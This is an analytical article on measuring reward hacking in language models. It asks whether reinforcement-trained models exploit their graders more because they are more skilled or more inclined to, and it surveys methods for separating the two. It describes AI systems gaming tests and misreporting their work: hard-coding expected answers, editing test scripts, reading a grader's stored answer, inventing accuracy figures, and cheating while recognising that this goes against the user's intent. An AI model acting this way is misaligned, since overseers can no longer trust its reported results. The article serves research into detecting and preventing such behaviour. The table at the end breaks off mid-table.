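# Capability differences as a confound when comparing how often base and reinforcement-trained models exploit their graders

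## What is compared, and why a higher exploit rate is ambiguous

Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Language models do it most visibly in programming, where they can pass the tests on their code without solving the problem. Several research groups have found that models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, reward hack more often than related models without that training. RL may have made those models more inclined to cheat or better at cheating, and a count of the runs in which they cheated is consistent with either explanation.

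### Training stages, graders and exploits

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model may answer a question or follow it with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model on example prompts paired with good responses so that it learns to reply as an assistant would. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The score often depends only on the outcome, such as whether the tests pass, and not on how the model reached it.

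Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such sequence in full in *Olmo 3*. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on long documents. For their reasoning model, they then used SFT, followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RL. They also released checkpoints, saved copies of the model from particular points in training, so a researcher can run an earlier and a later copy on the same tasks and attribute any difference to the training in between.

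The grader is whatever assigns the score, such as a set of unit tests, a checking script, a reward model (a second model trained to predict human ratings) or a language model acting as judge. Each measures a stand-in for what the designers want, so an agent can score well without doing what they want. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

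In the coding equivalent, a model must write a function that adds up the squares of a list of numbers, and it can see three tests: [1, 2] must give 5, [3, 4] must give 25, and [2, 2, 1] must give 9. An honest solution squares the numbers and adds them. A hard-coded solution checks for those three lists, returns 5, 25 or 9, and returns nonsense for any other input. Both pass every visible test. Nobody needs to cheat on a task this easy, but hard-coding also works when the honest function would take hours to write.

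An exploit is an action that scores well with the grader but that the designers did not intend. A model's exploit rate is the share of attempts in which it exploits the grader. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment where this rate can be measured exactly. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its solution file and the test file. A run counts as reward hacking when the test passes but a separate check, not used in training, shows that the original puzzle is unsolved.

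### The inference and its rival

When a later checkpoint exploits its grader more often than an earlier one, an observer may conclude that RL gave the model a tendency to pursue high scores by any means. The mechanism behind this conclusion is sound, because if exploits scored well during training, RL strengthened them along with everything else that scored well. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests leading models, treats cheating during evaluation as evidence of what a model learned in training, since the model receives no reward for its evaluation score. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of openly available models before and after RL, found a higher exploit rate after RL in each pair, and concluded that the behaviour arises from RL training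 for reasoning.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term reward-seeking for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A model can also take high-scoring actions, such as hard-coding, out of habit, with no internal notion of reward. Either would raise the exploit rate, and in both cases RL has changed what the model is inclined to do.

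The rival explanation is that the earlier checkpoint would also have exploited its grader if it had been able to. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) points out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses, and the poorer one then looks better behaved. Some exploits by recent models are intricate. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write fast code for a graphics processor, the model's program searched the running process for the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned that answer, and switched off the synchronisation on which the grader's timing relied. A checkpoint that cannot write such code will have a rate of zero for that exploit, whatever its inclinations.

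Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues encountered this problem. They tried to design tasks whose exploits take little skill, so that weaker models would give a usable signal. But they report that the models from before RL had trouble making progress in some of the more complicated tasks, such as one that involves entering data through a command line, and that this made exploiting impossible. Part of the rise they measured is therefore due to greater competence, and the pooled rates do not show how much.

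Ignorance of what the designers wanted is a less plausible explanation for exploits than it once was. The boat agent had no concept of a race. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, although on some other tasks it reliably judged its exploits to be acceptable. This is good evidence that the model can recognise cheating and still do it, but it doesn't show when in training the willingness appeared.

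Even if greater skill explains the higher exploit rate, the model may have had a tendency to cheat before RL. If the earlier checkpoint would have cheated had it been able to, it already had that tendency, perhaps from the pretraining text or the fine-tuning examples, and RL only added the ability.

### Capability and propensity

The two things are usually called capability and propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task if it "tried". *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds a proviso about unfavourable background conditions. "Trying" is an awkward notion for a language model, so in practice an evaluator tells the model to do the task, gives it suitable tools and enough attempts, and sees whether it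 succeeds. The capability that matters most for exploit rates is finding an exploit and carrying it out.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies to produce particular behaviours. A model's propensity to exploit is how readily it uses an exploit that it could use, when nobody has asked it to.

An exploit rate alone is not enough to determine either a model's skill at exploiting its grader or its propensity to do so. Suppose an early and a late checkpoint each make 100 attempts, and the early one exploits the grader in 4 and the late one in 40. If both could have exploited it in 80 attempts if told to, the early checkpoint used 5 percent of its opportunities and the late one used 50 percent, so propensity rose tenfold and skill did not change. The same exploit rates would result if the early checkpoint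 could have exploited the grader in only 5 attempts and the late one in 50, with each using 80 percent of its opportunities. In that case, skill rose tenfold and propensity did not change.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list this confusion among the faults of existing propensity tests, because when the situations in a test vary in difficulty, the propensity score partly measures capability. They wrote their own questions to be easy enough that ability would not limit the answers. *PropensityBench* (2025) addresses the same problem by testing what models would do if given dangerous tools, and reports that the propensity to misuse them is largely decoupled from general capability. That result does not directly apply to exploit rates, because a model on an ordinary coding task has to find the loophole itself.

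A low exploit rate is as ambiguous as a high one, because a model that rarely exploits its grader may still know how. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers took a model that had learned to exploit a flawed grader during training and switched it to a reward given only for real success. After 80 training steps the exploit rate had fallen to 3 percent, but direct probes found no measurable loss in the model's knowledge of the exploits. When the researchers brought the flawed grader back, the exploit rate reached 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

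Greater capability can also lower the exploit rate, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less need to exploit the grader. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini, which they used to write training examples, occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. So a checkpoint that has become better at solving tasks honestly may show a flat or falling exploit rate even if its propensity to exploit has risen on the tasks where it gets stuck.

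### The loose use of "base"

Many published comparisons include no base model, although discussions of the subject often contrast "base models" with RL-trained ones. In three of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, the earlier model simply lacks reasoning training. In the fourth, it is an Olmo 3 checkpoint that had already learned through SFT to imitate the output of two RL-trained reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers were unsurprised that this pair showed the smallest rise in exploit rate.

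Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), developers trained R1-Zero by RL directly on the V3 base model, with no other post-training. The V3 that Thaman tested came from the same base but was post-trained separately, mostly by SFT, so the comparison does not show one model before and after RL. R1-Zero's higher exploit rate could reflect something RL added, some restraint that V3 acquired in fine-tuning, or a difference in skill. Thaman calls the comparison observational and does not claim to have ruled out differences in capability.

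The term "base model" is sometimes used loosely. Khalifa and colleagues write that "base models" did not turn to cheating under RL the way models fine-tuned on tainted examples did, but most of the models they put straight into RL were instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow instructions.

A model released as "base" may have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) classes the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 base models as trained purely on next-token prediction, and the Qwen-2.5 base models as having instruction data in their pretraining. According to *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), the Qwen2.5 pretraining text included question-and-answer pairs written by earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training.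 The effect on behaviour was clear when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models mathematics questions with no surrounding prompt. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it a nearly pure base model.

A pure base model may fail at a task, and so at any exploit of it, because it continues the text in the wrong format rather than because it lacks the skill. Liu and colleagues found that the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B weights averaged 38.2 percent on five mathematics benchmarks when given the bare question and 0.0 percent with the prompt format used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

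About 1.2 percent of the roughly 15,600 fine-tuning examples that Khalifa and colleagues used contained cheating. Models trained on these examples entered RL with exploit rates near zero. During RL, the rate for one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose to between 80 and 90 percent, although the same model had not learned to exploit when it went into RL without those examples. Fine-tuning had given the model knowledge of a method, a readiness to use it, or both, and the exploit rate before RL barely reflected this.

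### What depends on the answer

The two explanations lead to different expectations about stronger models. If skill accounts for most of the rise, exploit rates should grow with capability gained from any source, including larger pretraining runs with no extra RL, and the growth should be concentrated in exploits that are hard to find or carry out. If RL changes propensity, more RL against flawed graders should increase the use of even exploits that the earlier checkpoint could already carry out. Højmark and colleagues hold the more worrying view, that reward-seeking will increase as developers scale up RL. They also point out that reward-seeking does not determine how a model behaves when no grader is present. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds mixed results on whether more capable models reward-hack more often.

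The choice of remedy also depends on why a model exploits its grader. Hardening the grader gives the model fewer opportunities. Thaman protected the files that matter to scoring, restricted access to others and checked intermediate steps, and the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent with almost no change in the share of tasks solved. This works against known loopholes whatever the cause, but it doesn't change the model's propensity to exploit, and Thaman expects diminishing returns as models learn to find subtler exploits.

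If the problem is propensity, developers have to change the training, and they can easily do it badly. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and suggests fixing the scoring function during training instead. Højmark and colleagues add that such penalties may teach a reward-seeking model only that a particular grader penalises a particular trick. If the propensity came from an earlier stage, as it partly seems to have in Khalifa and colleagues' models, a developer who changes only the RL stage may overlook the fine-tuning data where it began.

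## How finding, choosing and carrying out an exploit combine into one rate

A run adds to the exploit rate only if the model notices an exploit, chooses to use it, and makes it work. The rate is therefore a product of three probabilities:

exploit rate = P(notice) × P(choose, given noticed) × P(succeed, given chosen)

If a model notices an exploit in half of its runs, tries to use it in a fifth of those, and succeeds in four fifths of its tries, its exploit rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8 percent. Noticing and succeeding depend mostly on skill, while choosing to try the exploit is the step closest to propensity.

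Very different training histories can lead to that same 8 percent. In the invented training run A below, RL makes the model much better at noticing exploits and carrying them out, but doesn't change how often it chooses to use the ones it notices. In run B, the model was already good at both before RL, and RL only makes it more willing to use the exploits it notices.

| | Notice | Choose | Succeed | Exploit rate | Attempt rate |
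|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, before RL | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2% | 1% |
| Run A, after RL | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% | 10% |
| Run B, before RL | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 1% |
| Run B, after RL | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8% | 10% |

The starting rates differ, at 0.2 and 0.8 percent, but an evaluator who samples each early checkpoint 100 times will usually see at most one exploit from each. Counting all exploit attempts, whether or not they work, doesn't help, because the attempt rate still depends on whether the model notices the exploit, and it rises from 1 to 10 percent in both runs.

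### Dividing the rise between skill and choice

The rise comes entirely from skill in run A and entirely from choice in run B. Real training probably changes both. When it does, there is no unique way to divide the rise between them, because the same gain in skill produces more exploits in a model that is more willing to use them.

For simplicity, noticing and succeeding can be combined into one factor, skill, which is the chance that the model would find a working exploit and carry it out if it tried. Suppose skill rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and choice rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The exploit rate then rises from 1 to 12 percent, a gap of 11 points. If skill changes first, the rate goes from 1 to 4 percent, so skill accounts for 3 points and choice for the other 8. If choice changes first, the rate goes from 1 to 3 percent, so choice accounts for 2 points and skill for 9. Six of the 11 points exist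 only because both factors rose, and this method assigns them to whichever factor changes last.

The same thing happens whenever quantities are multiplied. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a sales forecast that is 22 dollars too high because it overestimates both price and volume. Price accounts for 16 or 10 dollars of the error, depending on which number the analyst corrects first.

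Demographers have dealt with this problem since at least 1955, when Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for explaining the difference between two groups' rates. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes the method as weighting the change in each factor by the other factor's average across the two groups. In the exploit example, skill rose by 0.3 and choice averaged 0.2, so skill accounts for 6 points. Choice rose by 0.2 and skill averaged 0.25, so choice accounts for 5. These are also the averages of the results from the two orders above. Economists use a more general, regression-based version, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

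Another method uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. Skill rose fourfold and choice rose threefold, so the rate rose twelvefold. Skill's share of that rise is ln 4 / ln 12, or about 56 percent, and choice's share is about 44 percent.

| Method | Points from skill | Points from choice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill changes first | 3 | 8 |
| Choice changes first | 9 | 2 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 5 |
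| Logarithms | 6.1 | 4.9 |

The logarithmic split fails if the early checkpoint never succeeds at an exploit, because its skill is then zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Mei and Lin replace zeros with a tiny positive number and test several values. With exploit rates, the result can depend heavily on the number chosen. If skill in the example had started from zero, substituting one in a thousand would attribute 85 percent of the rise to skill, and substituting one in a million would attribute 92 percent. The averaged split needs no substitution and attributes 8 of the 12 points to skill.

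Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, extends the averaged split to any number of factors. For three factors with early values A, B and C and late values a, b and c, the contribution of the first is

(a − A) × [(bc + BC)/3 + (bC + Bc)/6]

A checkpoint that starts with run A's poor skill and run B's reluctance has an initial exploit rate of 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.02 percent. If it finishes at the same 8 percent, the formula attributes about 2.9 points of the rise to noticing, 2.9 to choosing and 2.2 to succeeding. But choice accounts for only 0.18 points if it changes before the other two factors, and 7.2 if it changes after them. An analyst could truthfully report that the change in choice explains 2 percent of the rise or 90 percent of it.

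Kitagawa also offered a version that reports the joint part separately. Das Gupta prefers to divide it between the factors, arguing that there is no reason to treat the earlier population as the standard, and that dividing the joint part simplifies the picture without changing the factors' relative importance. In Das Gupta's example, the fall in the US birth rate between 1940 and 1988, the joint part is less than 1 percent of the change, so how it is divided hardly matters. In the exploit example it is more than half. Reporting averaged contributions of 6 and 5 points would hide the main fact, that the two changes multiplied each other, so it's more informative to report the results for both orders.

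### Capability as a mediator

Das Gupta cautions that the effects in such a split need not be causal. Establishing what RL caused requires knowing where capability sits in the chain of causes. In statistics, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If a laboratory gave more RL to its larger models, and larger models were better at exploits anyway, size would confound a comparison across those models. People often use the term more loosely for capability, which does make it harder to infer a stronger propensity from a higher exploit rate.

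Two checkpoints from one training run share the same size and pretraining. RL made the later one more capable, and the added capability raised its exploit rate. Capability is therefore a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. The extra exploits due to skill are a real effect of RL, so an estimate that subtracts them leaves out part of what RL did.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the quantities a researcher might want instead. In the table below, Y is whether a run contains an exploit, E(Y) is the average of Y, which is the exploit rate, and Z is skill. The values come from the two-factor example.

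| Effect of RL | Definition | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E(Y after RL) − E(Y before RL) | 11 points | How much more often does the later checkpoint exploit its grader? |
| Controlled direct | E(Y after RL, skill set to z) − E(Y before RL, skill set to z) | 2 points at z = 0.1; 8 points at z = 0.4 | How large would the difference be if both checkpoints had skill z? |
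| Natural direct | E(Y after RL, Z as it was before RL) − E(Y before RL) | 2 points | How much would the rate have risen if RL had left skill alone? |

A company deciding whether to release the later checkpoint needs the total effect, because users will get its skill and its choices together. The controlled direct effect, with z set high, suits someone worried about stronger models, because a change in choice that adds 2 points at low skill adds 8 at higher skill. The natural direct effect is useful for attribution. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headache side effect needs to know how well the drug would work if each patient took only as much aspirin as they would without the drug.

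The natural indirect effect leaves the treatment off and changes only the mediator. Here, it is the 3 points that RL's gain in skill would have added at the earlier checkpoint's level of choice. The natural direct and indirect effects sum to 5 points, and the remaining 6 points of the total effect are the joint part. Because the exploit rate is a product, the distinction between controlled and natural direct effects matters. In a linear system, where effects add, the two would be equal and there would be no joint part.

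The natural direct effect of RL can be zero even when RL has changed what the model would choose. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero, so the drug has no effect. Its controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero. The same problem arises with an exploit that only the later checkpoint can carry out. With skill held at the earlier checkpoint's level, neither checkpoint can carry out the exploit, so RL appears to have changed nothing. If an evaluator gives both checkpoints a working version of the exploit, a difference in choice can become visible.

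Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring the natural effect in people would require testing the same patients both with and without treatment. Robins and Greenland had defined this effect in 1992 under the name "pure direct effect", according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Checkpoints are easier to test because a researcher can run the earlier and later ones on the same task as often as needed. The remaining obstacle is that nobody can give the later checkpoint exactly the earlier one's skill and leave everything else about it unchanged.

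### How capability can lower the rate

RL also improves honest problem-solving, which tends to lower the exploit rate because the model has less need of exploits. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill with a similar pair of opposing effects. The pill is suspected of causing thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely, so its total effect could look harmless even if the pill were directly dangerous.

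Suppose a model exploits its grader only when it cannot solve the task. An early checkpoint solves 40 percent of the tasks and exploits the grader in 10 percent of the rest, or 6 percent of all tasks. A late checkpoint solves 80 percent and exploits the grader in 25 percent of the rest, or 5 percent of all tasks. The overall exploit rate has fallen slightly, while the rate among unsolved tasks has more than doubled.

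This effect probably matters in the data from *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). The researchers took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, and put each in a folder with a blank solution file, a script that runs the tests, and a file of test cases with their answers. The model had ten minutes and could read or edit anything in the folder, so it could hard-code the expected answers, have its program read them from the file, or change the tests. The researchers kept some test cases hidden, watched for edits to the test files, and had language models judge the solutions. People also reviewed flagged cases from the three commercial coding agents in the study.

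Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell as the share of problems solved rose. Gabor and colleagues warn against taking this as simply good news, because their set of problems is fixed and they cannot rule out that the hacking has moved to harder tasks. Each new model gets stuck on fewer of the 154 problems, so its rate would tend to fall even if its behaviour when stuck had not changed. The models are also separate releases whose training differed in many ways, and Anthropic may have trained the later ones specifically not to cheat. Harder tasks offer a partial check, and Thaman's benchmark includes hard variants.

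The results on problems with faulty tests are more informative, though the numbers are small. Nine problems had such tests, most of which accepted only one of several correct answers, so a sound solution could still fail. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hard-coded answers on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the 145 well-posed ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. Being stuck doesn't account for the whole difference, because hard-coding an answer is easier to excuse when a faulty test rejects correct solutions than when the agent is faking a solution.

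Thaman uses the same distinction to classify benchmarks. On this view, Thaman's own tasks measure the propensity to exploit when there is no need, because they have honest solutions. ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and only an exploit can pass them, is said to measure the capability to fabricate. The label for ImpossibleBench seems wrong, because a model that is able to cheat on an impossible task can still decline. Its pass rate therefore mixes capability and propensity, like any other exploit rate.

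### The bias from comparing selected runs

Comparing the checkpoints only on the tasks that each fails to solve honestly doesn't remove the confound, because RL changes which tasks those are. Suppose there are 100 medium and 100 hard tasks, and that either checkpoint, when stuck, exploits the grader on 5 percent of the medium tasks and 20 percent of the hard ones. The early checkpoint can solve none of the 200, so its exploit rate among unsolved tasks is 12.5 percent. The late checkpoint solves all the medium tasks and is stuck only on the hard ones, so its rate is 20 percent. The comparison would make the late checkpoint look much readier to exploit, even though both checkpoints are equally likely to exploit when stuck on the same task.

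Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) illustrate the general problem in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* with an imagined randomised trial of whether a civics class makes students more likely to vote. If the researchers look only at students with little interest in politics after the class, they compare students who stayed uninterested despite taking it with students who didn't take it, some of whom might have become interested if they had. Poorer students, who are less likely to vote anyway, may make up more of the first group. The class could then appear to reduce voting even if it didn't. Controlling for political interest in a regression causes the same problem.

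They also showed the bias in a real experiment on 1,234 people recruited online. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Reading this lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. When the researchers controlled for how far each participant thought the judge's ideology was from their own, the effect shrank to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. Among participants who felt close to the judge, the estimated effect was a 0.26 increase in support. The endorsement had made the judge seem more conservative, so the participants who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it.

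The bias can be any size and go in either direction, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. The mistake that causes it is also easy to make. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had conditioned on something the treatment could have changed.

For checkpoints, the safest remedy is to choose tasks by something training could not have affected, such as a difficulty rating from human programmers. On the 100 hard tasks in the example, both checkpoints have a rate of 20 percent, and the false difference disappears. This works when the comparison includes every run on the chosen tasks.

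Capability can still confound P(choose, given noticed), the middle factor of the formula, because this factor counts only the runs in which the model noticed an exploit, and RL changes which exploits the model notices. If the late checkpoint notices subtle exploits that the early one missed, and models are readier to use subtle exploits than blatant ones, the measured choice factor rises even though the model treats each exploit as it did before. Models do seem more willing to use some kinds of exploit than others. Gabor and colleagues compare GPT-5's exploitation rate of 44 percent on their nine faulty problems with its rate of about 0 percent on similar tasks in ImpossibleBench. They suggest that models are more willing to hard-code a correct answer than an incorrect one.

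Adjusting for capability across many different models also makes it hard to isolate the effect of RL. A model without RL that matches an RL-trained model's coding score must have reached it some other way, perhaps through a larger pretraining run. The two models then differ in size or data as well as in RL, and any of these differences could affect how readily they exploit a grader.

### Where the factors run together

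The formula is arithmetically correct for deliberate exploits, but its factors do not fully separate skill from propensity, because noticing an exploit depends partly on motive. A model that opens the test script to find out how it will be scored will notice more exploits than an equally skilled model that starts on the problem. If RL teaches a checkpoint to search for its grader, some of the rise in noticing reflects propensity, and run A would not be the pure gain in skill it appeared to be. Telling both checkpoints to look for exploits removes much of this difference in motive, so noticing under instruction is a better measure of skill than unprompted noticing.

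Choice also depends on skill. A model that predicts an exploit will fail has a reason not to try it, and better execution removes that reason. The choice factor can then rise because success has become more likely, even if the model's disposition to cheat hasn't changed.

Working habits also affect the exploit rate. Gabor and colleagues observed that Claude often made many small edits, while Google's Gemini tended to think for a long time before writing anything. They suggest that Claude may have exploited more because it had more opportunities and was reminded more often that tests were failing. If a model has a 2 percent chance of turning to an exploit each time it sees a failed test, it will do so in about 4 percent of runs with two failures and 18 percent of runs with ten. RL that teaches a model to test its code more often could therefore raise the exploit rate even if the model's skill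 at exploits and its chance of turning to one after each failure stayed the same.

Some apparent exploits involve no choice to exploit. In *EvilGenie*, Gemini deleted the test script in 3.4 percent of its runs on well-posed problems, always after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues attribute this to training that taught the model to clean up its own files, and they do not count it as reward hacking, but an automatic check for changes to the test files still flags it. Accidents like these raise the measured rate independently of the choice factor, and they can matter a lot for early checkpoints, whose rates are otherwise close to zero.

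An attempted exploit can also fail. In three runs on well-posed problems, Claude Code hard-coded answers for only a few of the tests, and at least two of these runs failed tests that the model could see. A study that looks for exploits only among passing runs would miss such failed attempts. Whether to count them depends on the study's purpose, because they did not earn the reward but are evidence about what the model will try.

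### Propensity as a position on a scale

The choice factor is a frequency measured in one set of situations. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues treat propensity instead as a hidden trait, which they estimate from behaviour across many situations. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, in which the chance of answering a question correctly rises with the test-taker's ability θ and falls with the question's difficulty b:

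P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and a sets how steep it is. More ability always helps. More of a propensity may not, so they give each question a lower and an upper limit and multiply two such curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ))

The constant A, along with an adjustment to the steepness for narrow ranges, makes the peak 1 in the middle of the range. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary ability model. One question, for example, offers a certain 10 dollars, a 50 percent chance of 30 dollars, or a 1 percent chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars. A very cautious model takes the certain 10 dollars and a reckless one gambles on the 500, so a model must have a level of risk aversion between these two to succeed.

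This approach uses the limits to describe the situation and θ to describe the model, so in principle a researcher could estimate the same trait from two sets of tasks that encourage exploits to different degrees. A raw exploit rate combines the effects of the situation and the model, so it shifts whenever the mix of tasks does.

To check that their estimates tracked behaviour, the researchers placed instructions before each question telling twelve models to adopt a trait at one of seven levels, from one extreme to the other. For most models and traits, the estimates correlated with the instructed levels at 0.9 or more. A propensity measured this way therefore depends partly on the prompt, so a fair comparison of two checkpoints has to use the same prompt for both.

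They then tested whether propensities help to predict which questions a model will get right. They started with a predictor that used ratings of how much each question demanded of 18 capabilities, then added ratings of its propensity demands. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 360 questions, half of which could not be answered from the supplied text, the added ratings usually improved the score by 0.02 or 0.03. On six existing benchmarks not designed around propensities, the gain was a statistically significant 0.019 when the predictor was tested on a benchmark it had not seen in training. When it had seen questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which was not significant.

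These gains are small, but they support the idea that propensities carry information that capabilities do not. The study measured four traits, which were a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, introversion and a readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. It did not measure grader exploitation, which would be harder to measure with similarly easy questions because few exploits are easy for an early checkpoint to find.

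## What comparisons of related models have found

Few comparisons of related models measure how well each model can exploit its grader when told to, but the exploit rates they report can still limit how much of a gap skill explains. Skill here means the share of runs in which a model could exploit the grader. If two models are equally ready to use any exploit they could carry out, their exploit rates have the same ratio as their skills. The later model's skill cannot exceed 100 percent, so the earlier model's skill cannot exceed the earlier exploit rate divided by the later one. If the rates are 4 and 40 percent, skill alone explains the gap only if the earlier model could have exploited the grader in at most 10 percent of its runs. If it could have done so more often, it was also less ready to exploit than the later model. Skill alone is therefore a poor explanation when the gap is large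 and the exploits are easy.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark gives a model a command line, a Python interpreter, a folder of files and 15 minutes for each task. The tasks belong to four families of six steps each. In Data Pipeline, the model cleans event logs and trains a small predictive model on them. In Log Forensics, it traces a fault through service logs. In Performance Optimization, it makes code faster, and in Multi-file Reconstruction, it rebuilds a dataset from fragments. The model gets some steps on their own and others in chains, where each step needs the previous step's output. The prompt does not mention cheating or monitoring.

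A rule-based program reads the log of each run and sorts exploits into six types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Copying the answers from a metadata file that the task never mentions |
| Tampering | Editing the benchmark script so that the code appears faster |
| Sequence manipulation | Inventing accuracy figures instead of training the model |
| Proxy gaming | Submitting one vague entry because the format check requires only one |
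| Special-casing | Writing a lookup table for the five files in the visible tests |
| Denial of evaluation | Stalling until the grader times out and drops the run from the score |

DeepSeek-V3 exploited the grader in 0.6 percent of runs (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5 percent). The design implies about 275 scored runs per model, or about two exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero. A gap of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

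R1-Zero's rate was similar in all four families, from 12.1 percent in Data Pipeline to 15.8 percent in Performance Optimization. Thaman also reports V3 rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for individual families, but these are hard to reconcile with the number of runs. Each family had about 70, so a single exploit would put the rate above 1 percent. V3's total is also sensitive to labelling errors. When Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, three were false alarms, all borderline cases of leakage, the only type of exploit listed as common for V3.

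V3 and R1-Zero were about equally good at the tasks: V3 succeeded in 77.8 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 81.2 percent. A difference of 3.4 percentage points in general competence can hardly explain a 23-fold difference in exploits. R1-Zero's true advantage may be even smaller, because a run that copies a correct answer from a leaked file counts as a success.

However, Thaman did not measure skill at exploiting, which differs from success at the tasks and can change a good deal during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, models became better at reasoning about exploits during RL before they began to exploit often.

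For skill alone to explain the gap, V3 must have been able to exploit the grader in no more than 4.3 percent of runs (0.6 divided by 13.9). The exploits were probably not hard enough to make the figure that low. In one run, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never opened the trained model. R1-Zero then wrote plausible accuracy figures in a report and submitted an empty model file. V3 completes 78 percent of these tasks honestly, so it can surely write a short report with invented numbers. The monitoring program also logs some attempts that earn no credit, so clumsy attempts by V3 would often have counted.

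V3 may still have noticed fewer exploits, for example because it opened the checking script less often. Telling V3 to look for exploits would have shown whether it could find them, but the benchmark has no such condition.

Thaman calls the result strong evidence that post-training dominated by RL is associated with more exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, calls it "suggestive evidence" about one model family. That description is fairer if the question is what RL caused. Thaman also finds higher exploit rates among the more RL-focused models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but those models are less closely related than the DeepSeek pair.

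### Making the honest route longer

Each step in the benchmark also has a hard variant, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants and 12 on the standard ones. Thaman's intention was to make honest work harder while leaving the exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose in all 13 models tested, including these five:

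| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
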